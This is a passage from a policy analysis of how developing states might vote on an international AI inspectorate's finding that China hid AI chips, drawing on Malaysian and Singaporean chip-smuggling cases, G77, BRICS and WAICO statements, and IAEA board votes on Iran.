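This could be seen as a delaying tactic, since Malaysia could find out who imports the chips by requiring an import licence and has chosen not to. But the United States can probably supply many of the names. In May 2025 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and under the new rules exporters must apply for a licence before they ship advanced chips to Malaysia. Sending the list would show whether Malaysia meant what it said, while refusing would give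 Malaysia a good excuse for doing nothing.

Johari's request resembles the NAM's appeals over Iran and Syria, when the movement urged governments with intelligence to hand it over. His is much easier to satisfy, because a list of customers would not normally expose a spy or an intercepted message, and he did not ask the United States to show its evidence to China.

### Do they cooperate because they need the chips?

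Malaysia had strong reasons to please Washington that were unrelated to the evidence. Data centres made up 43.9% of the investment Malaysia approved in the first half of 2026, or RM95.8 billion (about $23 billion). When the Megaspeed story broke, banks delayed roughly half of the financing deals for planned data centres. One banker told Teoh that "the moment the US launches a probe on you, no lender will touch you". An inspectorate might have no such leverage over the states on its board, so Malaysia's cooperation probably overstates how much help inspectors could expect.

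Dependence on American chips does not explain where Malaysia's cooperation stopped. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that on 1 December Anwar accepted the American rule for American companies but rejected limits on investors from elsewhere. He refused conditions that would keep China from investing or making chips in Malaysia. A week earlier he had said the chip curbs would not change Malaysia's ties with China and that he generally found Beijing easier to deal with, according to The Straits Times' *US chip curbs will not impact Malaysia's China ties* (2026).

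Malaysia needs its Chinese customers too. People in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity serves the Chinese market. Anwar acknowledged that Malaysia was not yet in a position to be rigid with either the United States or China, according to The Star's *Pragmatic approach needed in trade with US and China, says Anwar* (2026).

A government in that position will do what is necessary to keep receiving chips and say as little as possible about the customers. This would explain nearly everything Malaysia has done since March 2025, whether or not its officials believe the American claims. Malaysia's cooperation and its silence about China are therefore poor evidence of whether it trusts American intelligence.

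This explanation fits Singapore less well. Singapore began investigating Megaspeed before it knew the American government was interested, and it let Alice Huang leave when the evidence was insufficient. It then publicly criticised the American agencies on the day its digital minister began a visit to Washington to discuss the case and other matters.

But Singapore was under some American pressure when it acted. Weeks before the police case became public, Bloomberg had reported that the United States was investigating whether the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had obtained chips through intermediaries in Singapore. Singapore is also not typical of the Global South. It belongs to the NAM, but it is a rich trading hub that makes much of its money from being a reliable place to do business, and few other members could have run such a police investigation.

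### A law they had not agreed to

Both governments also had a reason not to help enforce American export controls, but they could not use it to refuse an AI inspectorate. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs says that it does not enforce "unilateral export controls imposed by other countries". If Singapore had joined an AI agreement, the limits on chips would no longer be unilateral, and it would be obliged to help the inspectors, whereas its help to the United States is voluntary.

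The two governments relied on their own laws for much of what they did on their own initiative. Singapore prosecuted fraud, and Malaysia used its Strategic Trade Act and wrote a permit rule. Under an agreement they had joined, they would plausibly hand over customs records or open a data centre to inspectors more readily than they do now. If some of the 20,000 chips had passed through Malaysia on their way to the inland site in China, any records Malaysia had kept could corroborate the American tip.

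The United States can blacklist a company by itself, and Malaysia can then comply without taking a position on China. These cases don't show how Malaysia or Singapore would vote on the governing board of a verification body.

The cases are a better guide to enforcement after a vote. Within eight days of the American blacklisting, Malaysia told its data centres to stop dealing with seven named companies, but it refused to shut out Chinese investors in general. An inspectorate would therefore be more likely to get Malaysia's help by naming particular companies than by asking for broad restrictions on China.

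## What do developing states want from international AI governance?

Malaysia is trying to keep both its American chips and its Chinese customers. Most developing states have few of either. When they speak jointly about AI, they mainly ask for help getting chips, money and skills. They also want a say in the rules and for the UN to host the talks. Their main joint statements of 2025 and 2026 do not discuss inspections, so the statements are a poor guide to how these states would vote on a finding against China, but they do show what each government might think it could gain or lose.

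### What they ask for

Delegations from 163 countries took part in the UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. Uruguay delivered the *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), which called AI "first and foremost, a development issue". The group wanted technology transfers, new voluntary funding, and permanent programmes to build skills and institutions. It proposed to judge the Dialogue by whether more developing countries gained access to technology, not by the number of meetings.

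The group endorsed safe and secure AI but said that such principles must come with concrete support. It did not mention limits on training runs or what to do about a state that breaks a rule. These omissions are unsurprising, since China takes part in the group's statements and an inspectorate was not on the agenda in Geneva.

Affordable computing power was also a theme of the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the first in its series to be held in a developing country. Its declaration recognised the importance of "affordability of and access to AI resources", according to Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026). By March, 92 countries had signed, according to *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026), a brief from South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries. The United States and China endorsed the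 declaration, which was easy to do because it contained no concrete commitments, as Daily Sabah noted.

At the summit, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a $3 billion fund to pay for skills, data and computing power in developing countries. At the 2025 price of $30,000 a chip, the whole fund would buy 100,000 chips for more than a hundred countries to share, only five times the number that China is supposed to be hiding at its inland site.

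BRICS leaders came closer to discussing chips in July 2025, when they asked for easier access to "AI technology and critical components". They also defended each country's right to write its own AI rules and opposed technical standards that would keep poorer countries' firms out of the market. Their guidelines cover only non-military AI, which leaves out some of the systems that would most worry a verification body.

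Developing states want jobs in international bodies as well as votes. In September 2026 BRICS leaders called for fairer geographical representation in the UN and other organisations, including at senior level, according to El Ciudadano's *BRICS New Delhi Declaration 2026 (Full version english)* (2026). In Xinhua's Chinese text, they also recalled the rule that no country or group of countries should monopolise senior UN posts. An inspectorate with a balanced board but mostly American and British analysts would go against the spirit of these statements.

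*Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), by the think tank South Centre, objects to leaving AI governance to "a handful of large economies alone". A scheme in which the United States and China verify each other, like the one Scher and colleagues drafted, would face this objection however well it worked.

Joint texts make these governments look more united than they are. In May 2026 BRICS foreign ministers could not agree on a joint statement because the Iran war divided them, according to an Al Jazeera report quoted in Backer's *Chair's Statement and Outcome Document at BRICS Foreign Ministers' Meeting* (2026).

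The Bennett School at Cambridge (2026) analysed 327 policy documents from four international groups and concluded that most of the world rejects a choice between the United States and China. That is probably what governments prefer, but the documents are weaker evidence for it than their number suggests. Two of the groups, APEC and the G20, include both powers, so their members could hardly have agreed on joint documents that took a side. The documents from the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) are better evidence.

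### The vote on the UN's scientific panel

On 12 February 2026 the UN General Assembly voted 117 to two, with two abstentions, to appoint the 40 members of its scientific panel on AI. The United States, which had asked for a recorded vote, called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting no. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and Ukraine said it objected to an expert whom Russia had nominated. Uruguay, speaking for the G77, regretted that there had been a vote.

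Developing states were evidently willing to support an independent expert body over American objections. Doing so took little courage, because the European Union and most American allies also supported the panel, and 72 of the UN's 193 members cast no vote. The panel also has very little power, so a government that supported it might still oppose inspectors who could demand a company's records or enter a data centre.

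Britain's representative asked the panel's members to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures. Doing so would matter far more in a body that received secret tips.

At the New Delhi summit later that month, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that "we totally reject global governance of AI", ThePrint reported. If the United States later dropped this policy, joined an inspectorate and sent it tips, diplomats would remember that it had opposed even a panel that writes reports. If it then used the new body mainly to accuse China, they could fairly ask whether it had come to support international rules or was only using them against a rival. The United States could answer more convincingly if inspectors had already visited American data centres.

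### China's organisation in Shanghai

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Eight more countries signed at the end of the month, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By 9 November, WAICO had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, Xinhua reported.

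The first 37 appear in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), which groups them by region:

| Region | Members in early August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Asia (16) | Brunei, Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Iran, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan, Vietnam |
| Africa (13) | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo, Zambia |
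| Latin America and the Caribbean (5) | Brazil, Cuba, Dominica, Nicaragua, Venezuela |
| Europe (3) | Belarus, Georgia, Serbia |

WAICO has a council that makes decisions and a secretariat that carries them out. Its priorities are training, matching suppliers of AI with countries that need it, and supporting the UN, so it is not a rival inspectorate. Xi Jinping also promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). That is a small number, but training is the kind of help the G77 asks for.

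Seven of the 11 BRICS members had joined by early August: Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran, Russia and South Africa. A year earlier, BRICS leaders had said that countries must avoid "fragmentation and duplication" in AI governance "at all costs", and that the UN should be at the centre. Joining a new organisation outside the UN seems inconsistent with that position, although Guterres did attend the signing. Some governments seem to strongly prefer a UN role but to be willing to give it up for practical benefits. If so, they might still support an inspectorate outside the UN, provided it offered them such benefits.

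China could not count on its 37 fellow members to vote against a finding. Vietnam joined despite its territorial dispute with Beijing, and joining a training organisation commits a government to very little. Most of the G77's more than 130 members have not joined. Egypt, Mexico, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia were not on the August list. Thailand was not on it either, although Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) notes that its prime minister attended the conference in Shanghai.

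India stayed out too. *The geopolitics of AI* (2026), an opinion article in The Week, warned that this risked isolating the country. Of the five states known to have abstained on Iran in both June 2025 and September 2026, only Brazil and South Africa were on WAICO's August list, so WAICO membership poorly predicts who would abstain on China. WAICO might still give Beijing a convenient place to lobby and benefits it could withhold.

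### Why counting chips could look like export control

In its *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) of 8 April, the G77 asked the organisers of the Global Dialogue to include the effects of "unilateral coercive measures" on developing countries' ability to build and use AI. At the UN, the phrase means sanctions and similar restrictions that states impose without the Security Council's approval. The group did not say whether it meant chip controls, and it did not repeat the phrase in its July statement.

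Several of these governments have direct experience with American chip controls. According to ThePrint, the Biden administration's "diffusion framework" put India in a "second tier" of buyers until Trump repealed it. The licensing rules of November 2026 cover Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries, including Indonesia.

Inspectors looking for hidden Chinese chips would ask an Indonesian official much the same questions as the US Commerce Department would: who bought the chips, where they are now, and who rents them. If the first case was against China and began with an American tip, the official could reasonably suspect that the United States was using an international body to enforce its export controls.

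An export control can deny chips to a buyer because the buyer is Chinese, whereas an agreement on training runs would set the same limits for a data centre in Texas as for one in China. But this difference would disappear in practice if inspectors rarely visited Texas, or if states that refused to join could no longer buy chips. Scher and colleagues include economic sanctions among the ways to bring in reluctant states, so this is a reasonable worry about their draft.

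The size at which a cluster becomes subject to monitoring also matters to developing states. Sixteen H100 chips, the most that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored, cost about $480,000 at 2025 prices, and a university could own more than that. The threshold is low because a cheat could otherwise spread a large training run over many small sites. But a government that had waited years for its first public AI cluster might have to admit inspectors on the day it opened, even though the cluster by itself would pose almost no danger. The scheme Baker and colleagues describe is designed to detect activity on thousands of chips, which would spare most developing states.

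Diplomats from developing states would also compare the agreement with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises a right to peaceful nuclear technology and promises cooperation in using it. Many of these states have complained for decades that supplier countries do not honour that promise. An AI agreement that only restricted chips would offer them less than the treaty, which they already consider unfair.

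### How much do they depend on Chinese models?

Chinese companies publish many of the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. These models suit governments and firms that cannot afford to train their own or do not want to send their data to an American company. BRICS leaders encouraged open-source AI in 2025, and WAICO promises to support it.

It is hard to tell how much developing states depend on these models. Third World Network, an advocacy group based in Malaysia, cites an analysis by the American think tank RAND, which found that American models received about 93% of visits to the main chatbot websites in August 2025 and Chinese models about 6%. Website visits are a bad measure of reliance on Chinese open-weight models because they leave out uses such as a hospital running a model on its own server or a local app built on one. The figures are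 also more than a year old and cover the whole world, including rich countries.

China cannot take back a model that people have already downloaded, so a government that voted for a finding would keep the models it had, but it might not get the next one. DeepSeek-V3, a free Chinese model from December 2024, has 37 billion parameters active at a time, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion units of text. By the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per unit, its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or three times the limit that Scher and colleagues propose. Under their draft, nobody could legally train a successor of the same size.

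The agreement itself would cause that loss, so a government that wanted a steady supply of better free models would have reason to object before joining. It would have less reason to protect a secret training run, because a company that published the resulting model would risk exposing the run. Penalties against the company could still interrupt its legal releases. Chinese loans and trade probably give most governments a larger stake in the accused state than Chinese models do.

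### What they would gain from inspections

Developing states also have good reasons to want inspections to work. Their companies train few of the most powerful models, but an accident or cyberattack involving such a model could still harm these states. A small country with few security specialists might have more trouble recovering than the United States or China. In 2025, BRICS leaders warned of computer attacks and other malicious uses, and said that artificial general intelligence controlled by a few could deepen inequality and create new kinds of dependence.

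No developing state could negotiate limits on American and Chinese AI companies by itself. An inspectorate would let developing states help police both countries, including the United States, whose intelligence they distrust. A government that rejects a well-supported finding against China to please Beijing will have a harder time insisting on one against the United States later. I expect this argument to appeal most to the governments most suspicious of Washington.

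The benefit of upholding a finding is shared and distant, while a delayed Chinese loan would hurt one government immediately. Any single vote is unlikely to decide the result, so each government has some incentive to abstain and hope that others uphold the finding.

Small states would also have to rely on the inspectors' technical judgement, because a mission with three diplomats cannot easily assess whether a building's power use matches its declared chips. In April the G77 asked the organisers to avoid overlapping meetings because many of its delegations are relatively small. Training engineers who could make such assessments would meet the G77's demand for skills and make a finding easier to trust.

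Some prominent people from developing countries have argued for strong verification. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate who now co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN in September 2025. Its signatories, including former Colombian president Juan Manuel Santos, wanted governments to agree on limits for AI, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The organisers said that a treaty would need auditable verification and an independent body to oversee it.

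At the New Delhi summit, Rachel Adams, founder of the Global Centre on AI Governance, questioned the pace of AI development. "I don't see why the technology can't slow down," she told Devex in *Special edition: The global south demands a voice on AI at India summit*. She was not calling for inspectors. Neither Ressa nor Santos was speaking for a government, and the G77 and BRICS statements do not include the demand for verification.

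### Public opinion of the two powers

Surveys show no general preference between the United States and China. In early 2025 the Pew Research Center interviewed more than 28,000 adults in 24 countries, along with a separate American sample, and asked whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. The median across the 25 countries was 53% for the European Union, 37% for the United States and 27% for China. But only nine of the 25 were developing countries, including India, Indonesia, Kenya and Brazil, so these medians mostly describe opinion in richer countries.

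Afrobarometer's interviews in 34 African countries between 2019 and 2021 found almost equal approval of Chinese and American influence. On average, 63% of respondents thought China's influence on their country was positive, and 60% thought the same of the United States. The interviews predate the wars with Iran and Trump's recent disputes with the UN over AI.

The ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore surveys people across Southeast Asia who work in government, business, research and civil society. Their views may be closer than the general public's to those of officials. The survey asks which power ASEAN should choose if it had to align with one. In early 2024, 50.5% of 1,994 respondents chose China. A year later, 52.3% of 2,023 chose the United States. Answers also varied widely by country. In 2024, about 75% of Malaysian respondents chose China, while 79% of Vietnamese respondents chose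 the United States.

Yet Malaysia told its data centres to avoid seven companies on an American blacklist, and Vietnam joined China's AI organisation. Both governments acted against the preference their respondents had expressed, presumably because chips, trade and good relations with a large neighbour mattered more. Few voters follow what their ambassador does on a technical board, and on one like the IAEA's they might never learn how the ambassador voted.

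The surveys also did not cover the kind of decision a governing board would make. A Kenyan who dislikes American policy might still believe inspectors who had counted the chips, while one who admires the United States might doubt its tips because its intelligence on Iraq was wrong. Pew came closest with its question about regulating AI, but it did not ask whether people would believe an American accusation that an independent body had checked.

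## Would they side with China, abstain or defer to the inspectors?

If inspectors have counted the hidden chips themselves before the governing board votes, most developing states will probably abstain, several will vote for the finding and only a few will vote against it. If the case still rests on the American tip alone, few will vote for the finding, and China may win open support from some states that would otherwise abstain. This forecast is an inference from votes on other subjects. Even if it is correct, we could not tell from the votes what the governments believed, because Washington and Beijing can both reward or punish them for how they vote.

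### The case for siding with China

A government that sells copper to China and owes it money has an obvious reason to vote no. It may also feel some loyalty to a country that presents itself as a fellow developing state, and it will remember that the United States misled the UN Security Council about Iraq.

A developing state could side with China without arguing that China was innocent. When the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, China and Russia joined Iran in a statement that the decision "risks politicizing what should fundamentally remain a technical matter", the Arms Control Association reported. China could say nearly the same about AI chips, and a diplomat who repeated it would sound as if they were defending inspections.

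Few developing states have gone that far for Iran. After the November 2025 vote, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela and Zimbabwe signed a joint protest with Iran, Russia, Belarus and China, according to The Caspian Post's *Iran and Seven Other Countries Release Joint Statement at IAEA* (2025). But Cuba, Nicaragua and Zimbabwe were not on the board, and Venezuela apparently had no vote, so their support for Iran did not change the result.

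Iran has also asked for votes directly. Iran International reported that before the November 2024 resolution, Iran's foreign minister called his counterparts in Algeria, Bangladesh, Brazil, Burkina Faso, Pakistan and South Africa. When the board next voted on Iran, in June 2025, Burkina Faso voted no and the other five abstained.

Beijing's calls would be harder to ignore, and most developing states on the UN Human Rights Council voted with China over Xinjiang. Developing states would do the same over the chips only if Beijing insisted on a no vote instead of settling for an abstention, and if they saw the case as a political quarrel and not as a broken promise. A vague report from the inspectors would make it much easier to see the case as a political quarrel.

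### Why abstaining is attractive

An abstaining government can tell Washington that it did not block the finding and tell Beijing that it did not support it. Many developing states are familiar with this position. All eight members that abstained on Iran in September 2026 were developing countries, according to Xinhua. When Pakistan abstained in June 2025, a senior Foreign Office official played down speculation about the vote, telling Dawn that the country had already been abstaining.

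Accused states welcome abstentions. According to bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026), Iranian spokesman Esmaeil Baghaei disputed after the September vote that there was any international consensus against Iran, since about a third of the board had opposed the resolution or withheld support. Only three members had voted no.

Abstaining would not hide a government's position from either power. Under the IAEA's *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors*, the board normally meets in private but votes by show of hands, and any member can request a recorded roll-call vote. China would be in the room and would see how each member voted.

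Abstaining is therefore safe only if Beijing and Washington both tolerate it. They probably would if the result were not in doubt. If one vote could decide the result, both would press the undecided governments to choose, as the Americans and their opponents did with the six undecided Council members in 2003. Some governments would also abstain because they thought the evidence was inconclusive, and nobody could tell their abstentions from those made out of caution.

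### When they might defer

Developing states regularly say they trust neutral inspectors, and have done so even when Washington did not. In November 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 146 to two for a resolution praising the IAEA's role as indispensable. The United States and Russia cast the two opposing votes, according to The New Region's *UN resolution lauding IAEA draws sharp criticism from Iran* (2025). Most of the 146 must have been developing states. Their support was easy to give, however, because the vote did not require them to find another country guilty of anything.

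The IAEA board's June 2022 vote is a more demanding test because 30 members supported a resolution on Iran that China opposed. The resolution was mainly a request for answers about uranium that the inspectors had found themselves, and each government that voted yes was one of many.

A finding on Chinese chips would need similar conditions to win their support. The inspectors would have to rely on their own evidence and state plainly what they found. Governments would also have to believe that voting yes would not commit them to sanctions, and that enough others would join them to make retaliation awkward. China could delay one country's loan quite easily, but punishing a dozen countries at once would be expensive and would draw attention to the chips.

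Even then, a yes vote would not prove that a government had deferred to the inspectors, since American pressure could produce the same vote.

### India's votes against Iran

In September 2005 India voted for a resolution that found Iran in non-compliance. The Embassy of India's *Explanation of Vote on Draft Resolution on the Iran Nuclear Issue* (2005) records the delegation's view that this finding was "not justified" because Iran had made good progress in correcting its breaches. India supported the text anyway because it allowed more time for diplomacy and did not yet send the case to the Security Council.

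India also had a nuclear deal with the United States to protect. The two governments had agreed in July that India could buy American nuclear fuel and technology, although it had never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The US Congress still had to approve the deal. Senior American officials told the news site Rediff that they were not using the deal as leverage, but they had warned India that the whole relationship, from defence to business, could suffer if it appeared to side with Iran.

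In January 2006, a week before the board met to consider reporting Iran to the Security Council, the American ambassador in Delhi, David Mulford, gave the next warning in public, saying that without India's vote the deal "will die in the Congress". CBS News' *Ambassador Warns India On Nuke Deal* noted that officials on both sides had previously avoided linking the two subjects so directly. India's government also faced pressure from its left-wing allies at home, who had accused it of selling out Iran in September.

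India's *Statement by Ministry of External Affairs Spokesperson* (2006) "categorically" rejected any link between the vote and the deal and promised that India would use its own judgement. India then voted to report Iran to the Security Council, a step it had been glad to avoid four months earlier.

Stephen Rademaker, a senior State Department official at the time of both votes, later said in Delhi, "I am the first person to admit that the votes were coerced," according to *So now we know for sure…* (Varadarajan, 2007). Mulford called the remarks attributed to Rademaker inaccurate. The Hindu, which had printed them, replied that its reporter had been in the audience of about 20 and had taken detailed notes, according to Varadarajan's *Americans disown Rademaker*. Rademaker had taken part in the nuclear talks with India and was well placed to know. But he had since joined a lobbying firm that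 worked for the Indian government, and former officials can exaggerate what their pressure achieved.

India's 2009 vote weakens coercion as an explanation. That year India supported another resolution on Iran, this time about a new enrichment plant. It passed by 25 votes to three with six abstentions, according to the foreign minister's answer to parliament in Lok Sabha's *Vote in Favour of IAEA* (2009). The nuclear deal was complete by then, so Washington could no longer threaten to withhold it. India may have objected to the plant itself, or wanted to protect a relationship that had become valuable for other reasons. It abstained on Iran in June 2022, June 2025 and September 2026, so its votes have not simply followed the strength of the inspectors' evidence.

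India's delegation itself explained that its vote in September 2005 differed from its judgement of the evidence, so this point does not depend on Rademaker's account. China could similarly win the vote of a government that privately accepted the inspectors' count.

### What aid and loans can buy

Governments also receive more aid when their votes become valuable. Ten of the UN Security Council's 15 members serve only two years, and *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) compares these countries' aid during their terms with their aid before and after. American aid rose by 59% when a country joined the Council, and UN aid rose by 8%.

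Aid rose when a country was elected to the Council and fell when it left, and the increase was larger in years of important diplomatic events. A country does not become poorer when it wins a seat, so need is a poor explanation for the increase. The economists measured aid, though, and a rise in aid does not by itself show that any country changed its vote.

*Buying Votes and International Organizations* links the money to votes, using data on the Security Council from 1960 to 2015. It argues that Washington pays openly, through bilateral aid, when American voters approve of the recipient, and uses its influence over an international lender such as the International Monetary Fund (IMF) when they are more sceptical. An American reward for a vote against China might therefore come as an easier IMF loan and never appear in the US aid budget. This would matter more now than when the studies appeared,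 because Washington closed its main aid agency, USAID, in 2025.

An AI board modeled on the IAEA's would offer the same opportunities. Under the IAEA's Statute, member states elect 22 of the 35 board members for two-year terms, and those members cannot immediately stand again for the same kind of seat. Many poor states would therefore hold a valuable vote for a short time.

Chinese finance is harder to study because much of it is commercial. *Apples and Dragon Fruits* (Dreher, Fuchs and colleagues, 2016) separated Chinese aid to Africa from loans on terms closer to market rates, and found that foreign policy mainly explained where the aid went, while economic interests better explained the loans. Friendly governments may therefore attract Chinese aid, so a recipient's friendliness to China does not show that the aid caused it.

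Researchers usually look for an effect on votes by scoring how closely a country's record in the UN General Assembly matches China's. Durif, Monnier and Di Meglio (2024), in *Chinese official lending, infrastructure development and bilateral political alignment*, calculated such scores for African countries from 2000 to 2020 and compared them with Chinese lending. These scores are difficult to interpret because African governments and China agree on many resolutions about development or Palestine, and would do so without any loans. It would be much harder for China to ask for their votes on whether it had broken an agreement.

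Debt may even weaken Beijing's influence. *Shifting political influence UN General Assembly behavior during debt crisis*, a working paper published by AidData, notes that earlier research linked official loans and aid to closer voting alignment. But it describes Chinese bailouts as opaque and expensive, and says they don't reduce what the borrower owes. A government near default may need Western lenders more than Chinese ones, at least for a while, and Western governments could then ask for more in return.

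These studies do not cover a technical board voting on China itself, so their percentages cannot be used to predict how many votes Beijing or Washington could win over. But together with India's statement, they show that a vote is not a reliable guide to what a government believes. Aid, loans and threats can lead a government to vote yes, vote no or abstain without changing its opinion of the evidence.

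### Which states would do what?

Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela and Zimbabwe would very likely vote no if they had seats and had paid their dues. Niger and Burkina Faso would probably join them, since both have voted with Russia and China on Iran. Pakistan's vote is less certain, because it usually abstains on Iran but is one of China's closest partners and supported it on Xinjiang. A clear count by the inspectors might be enough to persuade Pakistan to abstain.

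Brazil, Egypt, Indonesia, South Africa and Thailand are the most likely to abstain. They have substantial interests in both China and the United States, and enough diplomatic weight to resist some pressure from either. Of the five, Indonesia seems the most likely to vote no on a weak finding, because it opposed even a debate on Xinjiang.

Argentina, Chile and Peru are more likely to support a well-founded finding. The British government thanked all three for co-sponsoring the September 2026 resolution on Iran. Argentina and Peru had also voted yes in September 2005, according to the Sri Lankan Sunday Times' *IAEA: India falls flat in face of West's bullying tactics* (2005), so their support does not depend entirely on who is in power. But all three have much more to lose by offending China than they had by offending Iran, because China buys a great deal of their copper, soybeans and other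 exports. Colombia and Morocco also supported the finding against Iran in June 2025 and might do so again.

A secret Chinese AI project would especially worry India, the Philippines and Vietnam, given their territorial disputes with Beijing. The Philippines would probably vote yes. India's abstentions on Iran are a poor guide to its vote here, because it was friendly with Iran but is a rival of China. Vietnam has to live beside China, so it might prefer to help the inspectors privately and abstain in public.

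Small states with few resources are the hardest to predict. In September 2025 the UN Security Council rejected a proposal to continue sanctions relief for Iran. Panama, Sierra Leone and Somalia voted against it with the Western members, Algeria and Pakistan voted for it with China and Russia, and Guyana abstained (Mishra, 2025, *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*). Half of the six developing members other than China voted no, even though the vote was public and a yes would have helped another developing state. In a vote over the chips, the choices of states such as Ghana, Togo and Sierra Leone could depend on which lender they were negotiating with at the time.

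### How many votes would be enough?

The effect of an abstention depends on how the board counts votes. The IAEA's Statute requires only "a majority of those present and voting" for most decisions, including a finding against a state. Under the board's rules, members who abstain count as not voting. The two-thirds requirements in the same paragraph of the Statute apply to the quorum and to votes on the budget.

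A different board could require a majority of all its members (18 of 35) or two thirds of them (24). The table applies each rule to two real votes on Iran and three hypothetical votes on China. The real votes each add up to 34 because one member was behind on its dues.

| For–against–abstaining | Where the numbers come from | Majority of yes and no votes | At least 18 yes votes | At least 24 yes votes |
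|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19–3–12 | Iran, November 2025 | Passes with 86% | Passes with one to spare | Fails |
| 23–3–8 | Iran, September 2026 | Passes with 88% | Passes | Fails by one |
| 18–3–13 | September 2026, if five supporters abstained | Passes with 86% | Passes exactly | Fails |
| 14–3–17 | November 2025, if five supporters abstained | Passes with 82% | Fails | Fails |
| 17–12–5 | September 2026 board, if developing states voted as they did on Xinjiang | Passes with 59% | Fails by one | Fails |

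The Xinjiang estimate starts with the 17 developing states, not counting China, that had a vote on the IAEA's board in September 2026. If they split in the same proportions as on Xinjiang, about ten would vote no, five would abstain and two would vote yes. The estimate then adds the 15 members from outside the Global South to the yes votes, and China and Russia to the no votes.

Under the IAEA's rule, China could defeat a finding only if many states openly opposed it. If those 15 members voted yes and no developing state joined them, 13 of the 17 developing states would have to vote no to produce a 15–15 tie, which defeats a proposal. No board resolution on Iran has ever drawn more than three no votes from developing states.

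If the board needed 18 or 24 yes votes, an abstention would hurt the accuser as much as a no vote. Beijing would have less reason to demand open support, and Washington would have more reason to treat an abstention as hostile. The 24 votes needed for two thirds of all members would be especially hard to get. Even the September 2026 resolution on Iran, which was refusing to account for its uranium, would have fallen short.

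China would also have quieter options if the new board copied the IAEA's procedures. Any member can propose adjourning the debate, and the board votes on that immediately after a few short speeches. A cautious government could support an adjournment by saying that the inspectors needed more time, without defending China. The board can also decide, by a simple majority, that a new category of question needs two thirds of the yes and no votes. A 17–12 result would then fail, although 14–3 would pass.

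The United States would therefore take a risk by forcing an early vote. After rejecting a proposal, the board cannot reconsider it for four months unless two thirds of those voting agree. Four months would be ample time to empty a building of 2,500 servers.

### A forecast for the 20,000 chips

The following ranges are inferences made without a statistical model. They assume a board with the same members as the IAEA's in September 2026, including the one without a vote. They also assume that the United States and China have joined the agreement, that American data centres face the same inspections, and that the resolution imposes no sanctions.

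If the inspectors had entered the site and counted 20,000 undeclared chips, I would expect 18 to 22 yes votes, three to six no votes and abstentions from the rest. The 15 members from outside the Global South would probably all support the finding. The developing states most likely to join them are Argentina, Peru and the Philippines, perhaps with Chile, Colombia and Morocco. China, Russia and Niger would vote no, and Pakistan might. The finding would pass under the IAEA's rule and would probably pass if it needed 18 votes, but it would fail if it needed 24.

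If the inspectors had not corroborated the tip, the United States would probably avoid a vote. If it insisted on one, the yes votes might fall to between 12 and 17, and the no votes might rise to between five and 12. Some European governments might abstain too, since they trade heavily with China and several of them opposed Washington over Iraq. The resolution could still pass if the board ignored abstentions, but with the support of fewer than half the members. It would almost certainly fail if it needed 18 votes.

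A Chinese refusal to admit the inspectors would probably produce a result somewhere between these two. The inspectors could confirm the refusal without relying on American intelligence, but it would not corroborate that the chips exist. A 23-vote majority went against Iran after it refused to account for its uranium, although Iran's attacks on its neighbours may have contributed some of those votes.

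The forecast for a confirmed count would be too optimistic if Beijing made clear it would punish abstentions as well as yes votes. It could be too pessimistic if the finding blamed a particular Chinese company, because Beijing could then disown the project and governments could support the inspectors without calling China a cheat.

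## Which rules on foreign intelligence have developing states already accepted?

Most developing states have already signed treaties under which one government's intelligence can trigger an inspection in another country. Diplomats argued over the wording for years, knowing that inspectors might one day visit their own countries, so these rules are better evidence than a joint statement of what developing states can accept. The rules come from the nuclear test-ban treaty of 1996, the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, an IAEA dispute that states largely settled in 2014, and a 2018 vote on whether chemical weapons inspectors could name culprits. No state has ever used the inspection rules in the two treaties, though, which makes them easier to accept.

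### The test-ban treaty

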